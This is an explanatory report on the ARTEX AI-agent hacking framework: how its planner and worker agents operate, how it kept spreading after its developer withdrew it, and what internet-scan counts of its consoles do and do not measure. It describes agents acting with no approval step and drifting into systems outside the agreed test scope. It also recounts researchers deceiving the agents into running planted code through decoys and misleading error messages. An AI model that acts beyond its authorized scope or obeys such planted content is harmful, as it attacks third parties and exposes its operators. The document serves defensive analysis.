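# The spread of the ARTEX AI hacking framework after its removal from GitHub

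## What ARTEX is and what happened between July and December 2026

ARTEX is an open-source program in which AI agents carry out the steps of a computer intrusion. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October, after attackers had started using it, but it kept spreading. Researchers searched internet scan data from 1 June to 24 November and found 8,427 ARTEX control pages that anyone online could reach. Of these, 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

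Those numbers, which made news in early December, are a running total over almost six months. They count internet addresses rather than people, and many of the pages belong to researchers or to professionals who test systems with permission. The count is good evidence that installations of ARTEX multiplied after October, but much weaker evidence of the number of attackers.

### Penetration testing and the stages of an intrusion

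Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. Testers take most of the same steps as hostile attackers, such as learning which machines the target has, finding a way in, and seeing how far that way leads, so both use the same tools. A program can't reliably check whether its user has permission, so developers can only ask users to get it. The GitHub page of CyberStrikeAI, a program much like ARTEX, carried a notice that users should run it only on systems they owned or had explicit authority to test. The notice did little to stop attackers, as The Hacker News observed in *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

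Autumn-27 also described ARTEX as a tool for authorized testing. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, accepts in *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) that this was its purpose, but adds that both criminals and intruders with more specific targets were using it within weeks of its release.

Most intrusions go through similar stages, and security analysts have a shared vocabulary for them. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, sorted what investigators had seen ARTEX do under headings from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In the first stage, reconnaissance, the attacker scans the target's systems and works out what any stolen passwords or keys will open. The attacker may then get in through a flaw in a public website, leaked login details, or the account of a supplier the target trusts.

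Once inside, the attacker tries to keep access even if the original gap is closed. One common way is to plant a web shell, a small program that lets the attacker run commands on a web server. Attackers also set up command and control (C2), a channel for directing the machines they have broken into. ARTEX has no traditional C2 system of its own, and Cisco Talos found operators running separate remote-control programs alongside it. The attacker then seeks higher privileges, ideally an administrator's, and moves from the first compromised machine to others on the same network, which is called lateral movement. Stealing data by copying it out of the network is called exfiltration.

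The FBI wrote that attackers had used ARTEX to automate "multiple phases" of this sequence, from reconnaissance to exfiltration. The evidence is weaker for lateral movement, where the FBI listed only attempts on the servers that control a network's accounts, and security software on the machines had blocked them. Cisco Talos wrote on the same day that its researchers had seen frameworks of this type automate the whole chain of attack, but a few paragraphs later it described autonomous lateral movement as a future development. These two statements are hard to reconcile. It is safer to specify which stages the software handled in a reported intrusion than to call the whole intrusion automatic.

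### What an AI agent adds

Testers and attackers already had many automated tools before 2026. A conventional scanner sends a fixed set of probes to a target and returns a list of results. A person then has to discard the false alarms, pick a finding worth pursuing and choose another tool to pursue it. A script can chain several of these steps, but only in sequences its author foresaw.

A large language model (LLM), such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, is an AI model that produces text in response to text. An agent is an LLM that pursues a task by using tools, reading the results and choosing the next step, so it does the work that the scanner left to a person. The operator, whoever runs the program and gives it targets, states an aim in ordinary language. In ARTEX, one agent then divides the aim into tasks, and others carry them out with security tools, many of them the same free scanners that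 people used before. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, explains that the agents change tactics when an attempt fails and share what they find. If an agent finds a password, it can try it elsewhere without waiting for instructions.

ARTEX contains no AI model of its own, so an operator can switch between models. The FBI names American and Chinese models among those that ARTEX works with. In an interview for ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and the surrounding software to the chassis and wheels.

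ARTEX is an AI attack framework, which is software that lets AI agents plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion. CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI, Cairn and HexStrike AI are also AI attack frameworks. American officials call this kind of software an "agentic offensive framework". They also write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a Trump administration executive order directs them to (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The "SI agents" in the FBI's alerts are ordinary AI agents, and the term does not indicate how capable the models are.

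Officials and security companies make two claims about what these frameworks change, and the claims need different evidence. One is about speed and scale. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argues that the frameworks let attackers reach more targets faster but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. Meyers told ABC News much the same. According to the FBI's alert, in some intrusions with ARTEX, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

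The other claim is that ARTEX reduces the skill an attacker needs. The FBI wrote that it enables people with minimal technical expertise to run complex intrusions against several targets at once. Meyers went further, saying that a would-be attacker now needs only the intent. This claim is much harder to confirm from incidents alone than claims about speed. Investigators can often reconstruct the speed of an attack from a victim's logs, but they cannot tell from the logs who gave the orders or what that person could have done unaided.

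ARTEX runs on the operator's server, not on the victim's machines. The operator directs it from a console, a web page on that same server. A console is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach it, even if it asks for a password. Every version of ARTEX, including the renamed ones, displays the same small icon in the browser tab. Researchers could count the consoles because this icon serves as a fingerprint, a feature that identifies software from outside.

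### From release to warnings

Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 by publishing its code in a GitHub repository. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the repository, which is similar to bookmarking it. According to the FBI, malicious use began no later than August. By the end of the first week of October, security companies had publicly linked the framework to intrusions by state-aligned groups.

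The repository went offline on 8 October. The accounts agree that the developer removed it, although headlines have called this a takedown, which suggests that GitHub did. The FBI wrote that the developer "made the repository unavailable". Cox (2026) likewise reported in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that the author took the tool off GitHub, and cited a statement in which Autumn-27 disowned the attacks and announced a move to closed source. The Hacker News article with "Taken Down" in its headline also begins by reporting that the developer pulled the project.

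A developer who withdraws a project controls only their own repository. Any forks, which are copies that other people keep and can change, stay in place, though GitHub can remove those on its own site. The growth in consoles between 8 October and the December count is therefore evidence about the effect of a developer's withdrawal, but it reveals little about what a determined removal by GitHub would have done. An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the same day the original was removed.

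Reports of attacks continued through the rest of October. On 21 October, Microsoft reported a supply-chain compromise, in which attackers breach a supplier to reach its customers. Sabin reported that CrowdStrike had seen a single group use ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days that month. By then both spies and thieves were using the framework, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* also noted. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), published on 25 October, was an early government warning about how agentic AI in general speeds up attacks.

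The first counts appeared in November. On the 5th, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found 1,465 machines running exposed ARTEX consoles. The FBI issued its alert on the 13th, citing researchers who had found more than 1,600 in early November and adding that the true number of installations was probably much higher. The December figure of 8,427 is larger partly because it counts every console seen since June, including many that had since gone offline. Amazon and Cisco Talos published reports on the same day as the FBI. Within the same few days, Palo Alto Networks and Google described intrusions in which attackers had used Cairn.

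Canada issued a second warning on 21 November. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) covers CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI as well as ARTEX. Italian and Swiss agencies published their own warnings in the following week. On 30 November The Hacker News reported that ThreatBook, the Chinese security company that had bought CyberStrikeAI in September, was discontinuing the open-source version because attackers had abused it. As with ARTEX, independent forks stayed online after the owner withdrew the code.

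CISA's alert has the same date. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI attack frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had hit.

News outlets reported the count of 8,427 consoles on 4 December. A day later the FBI published a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describing ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. The notice dates AI-enabled campaigns to "at least October 2026", whereas the bureau had earlier given August as the start date for ARTEX alone. The October date presumably refers to the recent wave of attacks that prompted the notice, and August remains the start date for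 ARTEX. Skinner noted that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

### The kinds of evidence

No single source shows both how far ARTEX has spread and what people do with it. Analysts can read the code to establish what the program is built to do and how much it leaves to the outside model, but not whether anyone runs it. Researchers can use internet scans to count exposed consoles and see when each first appeared, but they cannot tell a tester's console from a thief's, and the scans miss consoles behind firewalls. GitHub's records of forks and stars help explain how the code stayed available after 8 October. They measure interest and copying rather than use, since many people who copy a repository never run the code.

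Researchers have examined ARTEX installations under attackers' control. These provide the most direct evidence of which models attackers choose and how much they intervene, and the FBI drew on this evidence when it reported that cheap Chinese models dominate. But it comes only from servers that researchers managed to see into, and probably few of those belong to careful operators. Incident reports draw on evidence from victims' systems. They can describe what the attacker reached and how quickly, and they often include indicators of compromise, which are traces linked to a known attack, such as an internet address or a file's hash. But they cover only intrusions that somebody noticed, and many of the companies that write them also sell protection against the attacks they describe.

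The servers and incidents do not show what the same attacker would have achieved without AI. Controlled tests, in which researchers choose both the target and the tools, are the best way to find out, though the target may be easier or tidier than a real network. Official warnings are useful mainly for what agencies have learned from confidential cases and for their advice to defenders. They are less useful for checking the numbers, because the FBI took its figure of 1,600 consoles from outside researchers and so does not independently confirm their work, and CISA has not said how many it means by "numerous".

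## What analysis of the code shows about how ARTEX works

Copies of ARTEX's code still circulate, so researchers can study the program without waiting for an attack. ARTEX is what programmers call a harness, software that mainly coordinates other software. An outside language model makes the decisions and existing security tools do most of the probing, while ARTEX passes messages between them and keeps records. Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords in code, told ABC News that ARTEX resembles a general agent such as Claude with security skills added.

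### How a goal becomes a series of tasks

ARTEX automates work that an attacker using a chatbot has to do by hand, such as carrying out each suggestion and pasting the result back. Cisco Talos describes a planner agent that divides the operator's objective into tasks, worker agents that carry them out, and a shared graph in which the framework records what they find. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that as late as September 2026, only the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from prompting a chatbot to using agents.

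In an invented example of how ARTEX's parts work together, a small bakery hires a tester to check its online shop and gives written permission. The tester opens the ARTEX console, enters the shop's web address and asks in ordinary language for it to find out whether a stranger could read customers' orders.

The planner, an LLM instructed to divide up the work, returns a short list of tasks. These might be to list the site's public pages, identify the programs that run them, and check the customer login. ARTEX then gives each task to a worker.

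A worker is also an LLM, but it runs in a smaller loop. ARTEX sends the model the task, the relevant facts so far and a description of the available tools. The model only reads and writes text, so it outputs a written request to use one of the tools, which ARTEX turns into a command and runs on the operator's server. ARTEX then returns the result to the model, which outputs either another request or a report that the task is finished.

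At the bakery, the first worker runs an ordinary scanner and finds the shop, a staff login page and an old test copy of the website that the designer forgot to delete. All three go into the graph, which is a set of items with links between them. One link might record that the test copy runs on the same server as the shop. A second worker tries the staff login, and the site locks it out after a few wrong passwords. The lockout goes into the graph too, so that no other agent wastes time on that login.

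The planner reads the updated graph, drops the login from its list and adds a task for the test copy. A third worker finds that the test copy shows any order to any visitor and confirms this with a dummy order that the tester had placed beforehand, which meets the goal. The tester writes a report, and the bakery deletes the test copy.

A forgotten test site is a realistic place for such a finding. The FBI wrote that ARTEX is especially good at finding and exploiting peripheral systems, such as supplier portals and legacy services, that get less attention than an organization's main applications. A human tester with two days may never reach these systems, while an agent can try them all for little more than the cost of running the model.

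The graph also makes up for a weakness of LLMs, which can process only a limited amount of text at once and keep no memory between calls, so the program must resend any earlier information they need. Scanner output can run to thousands of lines, but with a shared record, the planner can work from the main findings, and several workers can pursue different leads at the same time without each having to read all of the others' work.

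Defenders can see some of this design in ARTEX attacks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed ARTEX traffic in November. OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026), a partly machine-generated summary of that analysis, lists a "think-then-act" rhythm and self-correction among the signs of ARTEX activity. The rhythm is consistent with an agent that has to wait for the model between steps. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in one hour, or about one every 13 seconds. A person could hardly read results and type new commands at that pace for an hour. A conventional scanner is much faster, however, because it sends many requests every second without stopping to interpret the answers.

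Individual steps can still be very fast. The FBI described checks lasting less than a second in which ARTEX worked out what stolen cloud credentials gave access to. An agent can start a script that makes many such checks in a row, and the model then needs to read only the results. The agents can also write their own tools. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes a test by the Danish security consultancy Baldur Security in which ARTEX found a new address belonging to its target and started building software to scan it.

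### Approval and scope

Once a user has typed the goal, nobody has to approve what ARTEX's agents do next. Café Security Research reviewed the source code in late November without running it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that the researchers found an approval step in the engine underneath ARTEX, but that ARTEX skips it for every agent. Such a step normally pauses the program until a person agrees to an action. Cisco Talos writes that ARTEX needs relatively little operator input, which is partly because its developer chose to leave out this pause and only partly because of the models' skill.

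The same review found that ARTEX enforces the scope of a test, meaning the list of systems the tester may touch, only in its own records. It does not check the commands that agents run. Suppose the bakery's old test site had been on the web designer's server, which the bakery had no right to offer for testing. ARTEX might keep that server out of its graph, but a worker's command could still reach it.

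Joensen calls this problem scope drift. Companies often leave old entries in the internet's address system, and some now lead to machines that belong to somebody else. In Baldur's tests, ARTEX quickly began to reason about companies that resembled the target but were out of scope. Joensen concluded that it was "extremely immature" for professional testing under agreed rules, and added that attackers have no such rules. The criticism is fair, because the developer described ARTEX as a tool for authorized tests within defined scopes. But the missing controls don't show that the developer was insincere, since a hurried programmer could easily have left them out.

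### Models and tools from outside

The operator must connect a model before using ARTEX, usually through an account with a company that charges for use. According to Cox, this is all a user needs to do before ARTEX creates its specialized agents. A stronger model can make the same copy of ARTEX more capable with no change to the code. The model also largely determines which tasks the agents will refuse.

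Operators can also add tools to ARTEX through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Without a standard, a programmer would have to write a separate connection between each tool and each agent program. With MCP, each tool comes with a small server program that describes what the tool can do and how the model can call it, so an operator can connect any compatible tool without rewriting ARTEX. The bakery's tester might add a program that formats the final report, but an attacker might add much more harmful tools.

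According to Cisco Talos, operators make up for ARTEX's lack of built-in command and control by connecting it to other programs through MCP. Its researchers found ARTEX alongside programs including VShell and AdaptixC2, which control compromised machines, and GoPhish, which sends fake emails to test whether staff will fall for them. The explanation is plausible, but finding two programs on one server does not prove that they work together. An operator could instead let ARTEX find a way in and then use the remote-control program by hand.

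Because ARTEX is modular, what it can do depends on the models and tools each operator uses with it, so one operator may succeed where another with an identical copy fails. An investigator who finds a remote-control program on a victim's network also can't assume that ARTEX put it there.

### Why copies are cheap to make and run

Autumn-27 wrote ARTEX in Go, a programming language that normally turns a project into a single program file containing most of what it needs to run. In the copy Baldur tested, this file was about 50 megabytes, smaller than many phone apps. It ran in a container, which packages a program with its supporting files and partly isolates it from the rest of the machine. Anyone with the package can start it on almost any rented server.

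The operator's server does not need to be powerful, because the large language model runs on the model provider's expensive chips. The server only has to send text, run scanners and store results. Most of the continuing cost is therefore the provider's bill, which grows with the amount of text the agents read and write.

Copies of ARTEX also do not seem to depend on anything the developer controls. The files in Baldur's copy are dated late November, about seven weeks after Autumn-27 withdrew the repository, and the program still worked. Anyone with the code can change the name, and several people have published ARTEX under new ones. However, the withdrawal left people who keep copies to find and fix faults themselves, because Autumn-27 announced, according to Cox, that there would be no more updates.

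ARTEX sends its requests from the operator's server, much like a visitor's browser, so a search of the victim's computers may find no ARTEX program file even after a serious intrusion, though other traces may remain. The FBI listed web shells and remote-control programs that attackers had left behind, and Huntress found "intent IDs" that had leaked during intrusions, presumably labels the framework uses to track its tasks.

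Such traces help only if defenders notice them in time. In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Amazon executives warn that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave recognizable marks. The FBI similarly said that ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that may set off alarms, but that attackers may reach their objective before defenders have coordinated a response.

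### Flaws in ARTEX itself

ARTEX has to read whatever its target sends, even if the target is hostile. At the end of November, Baldur and NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, separately showed that a system under attack could make ARTEX run arbitrary code. The Hacker News reported both tests on 1 December and noted that the teams had used different models and tricks.

NebuSec built seven decoy web services and pointed unmodified copies of ARTEX at them. Each decoy hid the company's code inside something an agent might handle while working, such as a backup file or a code repository. With the first six decoys, ARTEX ran the hidden code in 33 of 36 attempts, once after only 27 seconds. NebuSec added the seventh decoy later, and it worked in all eight attempts.

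Plain instructions were much less effective. NebuSec also planted eight direct prompt injections, which are texts that try to give an AI model new orders. The agent downloaded seven of them and obeyed none. Another 17 attempts to slip commands into the data that ARTEX processed also failed. The models seem to have been fairly good at detecting orders from outside sources, but poor at noticing when routine work was dangerous.

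Baldur's test fits that pattern. Joensen planted what looked like a leaked key on the consultancy's website, with a note that led to a script. The agent fetched the script, considered whether it was a trap and refused to run it. Joensen then had the server return misleading error messages, which made running the script look like an ordinary step in fixing a fault. The agent eventually ran it, which gave Joensen remote access to the environment where ARTEX was running.

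These results are good evidence that the flaw exists, but weak evidence of how often exploiting it would work against real attackers. NebuSec chose the decoys and gave its two model setups different tasks, so the rate of 33 in 36 applies only to those conditions. Baldur documented one successful run, with GLM-5.3. An operator who used a more cautious model or watched the console might be less vulnerable.

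ARTEX's more basic flaw is that it runs its agents' commands in the same container that holds the console and the operator's passwords and keys. A better model would not fix this. A safer design would run each agent in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system. Joensen names Strix, another open-source testing program, as one that does this properly. Anyone who has a copy of ARTEX could make the same change.

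Neither team showed a way out of the container and onto the machine underneath, though some accounts exaggerate how far an intruder gets. Landymore (2026), in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, writes that ARTEX is not sandboxed from the rest of the computer, so an intruder could look around freely. Even without leaving the container, an intruder would find most of what they want. Joensen could have shut down the console, copied its secrets, or forged the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

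A defender who got that far might learn which model accounts the operator was paying for and, if the graph was intact, what the agents had found and which other organizations they had attacked. This could help warn victims who did not yet know. A rival criminal could use the same information to take over the access the first attacker had gained. Legitimate testers face the same danger, because their copies of ARTEX may hold the weaknesses of every client they have examined.

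The law gives private defenders little room to exploit the flaws. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization, and it has no general exception for victims who hack back. It also makes it a crime to send code that deliberately damages a machine. A defender could argue that the attacker's agent fetched the planted code itself, but that would be a risky defence if the code then copied out the operator's passwords. NebuSec and Baldur avoided the problem by attacking copies of ARTEX that they ran themselves. Police with a warrant have more legal room to exploit the flaws.

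Even where the law allowed it, striking back could hurt the wrong person. Attackers often work from machines rented under false names or stolen. Because of scope drift, an ARTEX server probing a company may also belong to an authorized tester whose agents have moved beyond their approved targets. Jungco (2026), in *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked*, instead emphasizes ordinary defence, citing an expert at the security company Arctic Wolf on how to prioritize detection, prevention and containment.

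Defenders can still exploit how easily ARTEX is deceived. In an earlier part of the Baldur test, Joensen set up an address that led ARTEX back to its own machine, and the agents began attacking that machine. This did no lasting damage, but it used up tokens, the units of text for which model companies charge. In its summary, OffSeq recommends keeping error messages uninformative and quietly slowing suspicious traffic, which deprives the agents of the feedback they need to correct themselves. Decoys can also serve as alarms. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, by the security company Tracebit, describes 59 test runs in Amazon's cloud. In every run, ARTEX touched a canary, a planted item that no legitimate user has reason to open.

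### Who uses a copy, and with what success

The code is the same whether a security tester or a thief runs it, so it cannot identify the operator or the targets. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework to speed up work they already did, including reconnaissance and attacks on login details. Microsoft had to connect the groups to ARTEX through other evidence. Sometimes even a server used in an attack does not reveal who the attackers are. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes infrastructure behind a campaign that stole data from financial institutions, but the company could not identify the attackers.

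The code doesn't fully show how involved human operators are. Café Security's review established that ARTEX lets agents act without approval, but an operator can still watch the console and step in. Researchers had to look at consoles in use to find out what operators do. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers could set an initial objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement.

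Analysts can learn even less about success rates from the code, because these depend on the model, the added tools and above all the target. The NebuSec and Baldur tests measured how easily a target could trick ARTEX, not how often ARTEX breaks in. Tracebit also expects copies of ARTEX to keep diverging, and the FBI mentions a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, so the code that Autumn-27 published may differ from the copy used in a particular attack.

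## Internet scans: what the count of 8,427 consoles measures

The best evidence of how many people run ARTEX comes from companies that search the internet for its consoles. Intezer, which sells software for investigating security alerts, got the largest count, 8,427 consoles. Its researchers used records that another company, Validin, had collected by crawling the internet.

The number became widely known through an unsigned article in The Hacker News that links to Intezer's blog. The article also argues that lists of known bad addresses become outdated too quickly, and that security teams should look for suspicious behaviour instead. Intezer sells alert investigation, so it has a commercial reason to promote that advice and to publicize a large number. But anyone with access to Validin's records could repeat the search, which makes the count easier to check than most claims about ARTEX.

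### How an internet census works

Every machine directly reachable over the internet has a numerical IP address. The older kind, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 2013, researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that could do this from one machine in under 45 minutes. Censys, the company behind an earlier ARTEX count, grew out of the same group's work.

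ZMap's 45-minute scan covered only one port per address. Ports are numbered channels that let several programs share an address, and each address has 65,536 of them. Checking every port on every address at that speed would take more than five years. Census companies use many machines but still have to check some ports more often than others.

When a port responds, the crawler requests a web page, as a browser would, and stores what it receives, including the page's title and icon. Repeated visits build a dated history of each address, which researchers can later search for software that nobody was looking for at the time of the visit.

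Intezer's researchers searched Validin's history for ARTEX's icon. Crawlers usually store an icon with its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Identical files always have the same hash, and even a small change almost always produces a different one. According to The Hacker News, renamed forks such as ScopeWeaver and ARTEX-Pro kept the icon, so the same search could find them too. The search would miss any console whose operator had replaced the icon.

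About three-quarters of the consoles in Validin's records were on ARTEX's default port, so a scan of only that port would have missed about a quarter of them. The records presumably also omit some consoles on ports that Validin seldom scans.

### New consoles before and after the withdrawal

The search went back to June, so it covers the whole period from the framework's release to late November. Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 first appeared after the framework was withdrawn, which leaves 831 from before.

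The later consoles appeared over 47 days, at an average of about 1,130 a week. The Hacker News reports 900 to 1,300 a week for this period, compared with fewer than 10 a week in August. According to the article, withdrawing the code was meant to slow ARTEX down, but "the opposite happened".

That comparison leaves out September. Fewer than 10 consoles a week appeared in August, so that month accounts for at most about 40 of the 831 early consoles. If July added no more than August, at least 750 appeared between the start of September and 8 October, or about 140 a week. The weekly rate had therefore risen at least fourteenfold before the developer withdrew anything. It then rose about eightfold more, although the increase on 8 October itself was probably smaller, because the rate was presumably still climbing in the first week of October.

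The withdrawal did not stop the growth. The scans cannot show whether it sped the growth up, because news of the attacks, new copies of the code and the withdrawal all came within a few weeks of each other.

The rate also seems to have levelled off. It stayed between 900 and 1,300 a week, a narrow range after such fast growth. Even if the lowest week came first and the highest last, the rate rose by less than half in almost seven weeks. The running total kept climbing roughly in a straight line.

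Changes in the crawl could have distorted this curve. If Validin began checking ARTEX's usual port more often once the framework was in the news, some of the October jump would come from better searching. But other companies also found well over a thousand consoles in early November, so most of the growth since August must be real.

### What the language of the interface shows

Among consoles with a readable title, 80% had a Chinese interface, 19% an English one and about 1% a Korean one. The Hacker News warns that this is the language of the installed copy and may not be the operator's own. Operators who don't read Chinese can have a browser translate the page automatically, and some might prefer the original to a copy translated by someone they don't know.

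The figures are more useful as evidence about which copies people install. Nearly all the consoles appeared after the English translation came out on 8 October, yet most had the Chinese interface. Even if every console had a readable title, the 19% in English would be only about 1,600, while GitHub users had by then made more than 6,900 forks of the translation. Many people who forked it evidently never put it on a server that a crawler could reach.

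### How long the consoles stayed online

The median console stayed reachable for 8 days, and 1,458 consoles (17%) stayed reachable for 30 days or more. Both figures are probably too low, because the data stop on 24 November, when many consoles were still running.

Consoles that first appeared after 25 October could not have reached 30 days before the data ended. At the average weekly rate of new consoles, about 4,850 of the 8,427 appeared after that date, and about 3,580 appeared early enough to last 30 days. The 1,458 consoles that did last that long are about 41% of those 3,580. The weekly rate varied somewhat, but any pattern within the reported range gives a share between roughly 37% and 48%.

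The median has the same problem. Roughly 1,100 consoles first appeared in the last week of the data. If Intezer measured each console's lifetime from first sighting to last, these all count as lasting a week or less, even if they are still running. Without them, well over half of the consoles lasted longer than 8 days.

Counting consoles by IP address has a similar effect. If an operator runs a console for four weeks but moves it to a new server after two, the records show two consoles that lasted two weeks each.

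Even after these corrections, many consoles disappeared quickly, and crawl data would not show why. Someone curious about ARTEX might rent a server, try the program over a weekend and delete it. A professional tester might shut the server down at the end of a job. An attacker might move the console to another address to avoid being blocked, or put it behind a firewall and keep using it.

### Snapshots and running totals

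News reports in November gave much lower numbers than 8,427, largely because those numbers covered only the consoles online at about the same time, rather than all the consoles seen over a longer period. Similarly, a hotel with 100 single rooms, full every night, could have 3,000 guests in a 30-day month if each stayed one night, but never more than 100 at once.

The figure of 8,427 is a running total, so it would have stayed the same even if every operator had switched ARTEX off on 25 November. The number of consoles online in the last week of the data is a better measure of ARTEX's size in late November, and The Hacker News puts it at about 4,200. The other consoles, about half of the total, had already gone offline or moved to addresses where the crawler had not found them.

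The Censys figure of 1,465, which Lake reported on 5 November, was a count of hosts (machines connected to the internet) at one point in time. Poireault (2026), in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, reports that Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher who made the count, then looked for duplicates and found that about 650 of the hosts were in two blocks of hosting and had identical configurations. Excluding these left about 815 deployments that looked distinct.

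Cutler's adjustment removes 44% of the hosts (650). Several hundred identical machines in two places suggest that one or two parties set them up from a template. They could belong to an attacker with a large operation, a company that rents out ready-made ARTEX servers, or researchers running decoys. If a company was renting them out, each machine could have a different customer, and the adjustment would remove too many. But one person can rent servers from several companies, so the 815 distinct-looking deployments may belong to fewer than 815 operators.

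Also on 5 November, Check Point reported that it had identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, of which 1,608 were still live and open to the public. The live count is within 10% of Censys's, which is good evidence that a scan at about that time would find roughly 1,500 consoles.

The FBI's figure of "over 1,600" for early November matches Check Point's 1,608 and probably comes from it rather than from a third, separate count.

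Arete, a company that helps businesses respond to attacks, published a later count after the FBI's alert of 13 November. Its *ARTEX Pentesting Platform Abused by Cybercriminals* lists about 4,100 IP addresses "potentially hosting" ARTEX. This is close to the 4,200 from Validin's records, but some of the addresses may be false matches, and others may have gone offline since Arete began tracking them.

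| Source | Date or period in 2026 | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, for Censys | Early November | Hosts with an exposed console | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Early November | Live consoles open to the public | 1,608 |
| Check Point | Up to early November | Systems that had ever hosted ARTEX | 2,557 |
| Arete | After 13 November | Addresses potentially hosting ARTEX | About 4,100 |
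| The Hacker News, for Intezer | Last week of data, to 24 November | Addresses with a console online that week | About 4,200 |
| The Hacker News, for Intezer | 1 June to 24 November | Addresses that had ever shown a console | 8,427 |

The count rose from about 1,500 in one snapshot to about 4,200 in another, a large increase that probably overstates ARTEX's growth. Comparing only the first and last rows overstates it more, giving an almost sixfold increase in under three weeks.

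Too few of the earlier consoles could have survived into the last week. About 1,100 of the 4,200 were new that week, so about 3,100 had appeared earlier. Censys had found 1,465 on or shortly before 5 November, and at the average rate about 2,100 more would have appeared by 17 November, for a total of about 3,600. About 86% of those would have had to survive for 3,100 to be online in the last week, which is unlikely given how many consoles disappeared within days.

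The most likely explanation is that Validin's crawl found consoles that Censys's scan did not, perhaps because it covered more ports. The two companies may also treat duplicates differently. A search covering a week also picks up consoles that were online for only a day or two, many of which a snapshot would miss.

The running totals differ in the same direction. At the average rate, Intezer's total would have been about 5,400 on 5 November, more than twice Check Point's 2,557. It would have passed 2,557 around 19 October, so timing alone could explain the gap only if Check Point's data were more than two weeks old when the company published them. Different coverage probably explains some of the gap.

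Numbers from different companies should therefore not be joined into one growth curve. The weekly figures from Validin's records are better evidence of growth because they come from one crawler and one method, even if the crawler's coverage changed somewhat.

### Errors that make the count too high

The Hacker News acknowledges that a console counts twice if it moves to another server. Such moves could greatly inflate the running total. For example, an operator who moved to a new address every 8 days after the withdrawal would account for six of the 7,596 later consoles. Operators can change addresses without trying to hide, because cloud companies often assign a new address when a customer stops and restarts a server.

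The weekly figure is also preferable to the total because moves affect it much less. An operator who moved once during the last week of the data would be counted twice among the 4,200, but most consoles would not have moved in so short a time.

Identical machines like those Cutler found would inflate both figures. If the same share of the 4,200 consoles were clones, about 2,300 distinct-looking deployments would remain. This estimate is only illustrative, because the two blocks of hosting may not have grown in proportion to the rest.

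The total also includes consoles belonging to researchers and red teams (testers hired to imitate attackers). If the console Joensen used in Baldur's test was reachable from the internet, a crawler would have recorded it just as it would a thief's. Tracebit carried out 59 test runs, and a company that started a new server for each of that many runs could add 59 addresses by itself.

Such users probably became more common as the total rose. Before October, few defenders had heard of ARTEX. Once it was in the news, security companies had good reason to install it, study its traffic and write rules for detecting it. The share of harmless consoles may therefore be higher among the 7,596 than among the 831, though the scans cannot measure this.

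Some consoles may also be fake. Researchers often set up honeypots, decoy systems that imitate real software to record who looks for it. Some honeypots imitate many products at once, returning several well-known icons and titles from a single address. Census companies try to filter these out, but a search that relies on one icon can easily count them as real consoles.

### Errors that make the count too low

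The largest group of consoles missing from the count is probably those that internet scans cannot reach. An operator can put a console behind a firewall, allow connections only from certain addresses, or run it on a laptop at home, where the router normally blocks incoming connections.

The FBI's alert mentions hidden consoles but does not estimate their number, and outsiders have no obvious way to do so. There could be several times as many hidden consoles as exposed ones, or far fewer.

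Crawlers can also miss a console that is technically open. Some operators block the addresses that known census companies use. Others put their servers behind a shared service such as Cloudflare, so a crawler that tries the bare address reaches the service instead of the console. IPv6, the newer address system, has far too many addresses to try them all. A console that runs for only a few hours may start and stop between two scans.

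Counting by address can also undercount consoles. Two copies of ARTEX on different ports of one machine share an address and count as one. A whole team can also share a single console, so there may be more users than consoles.

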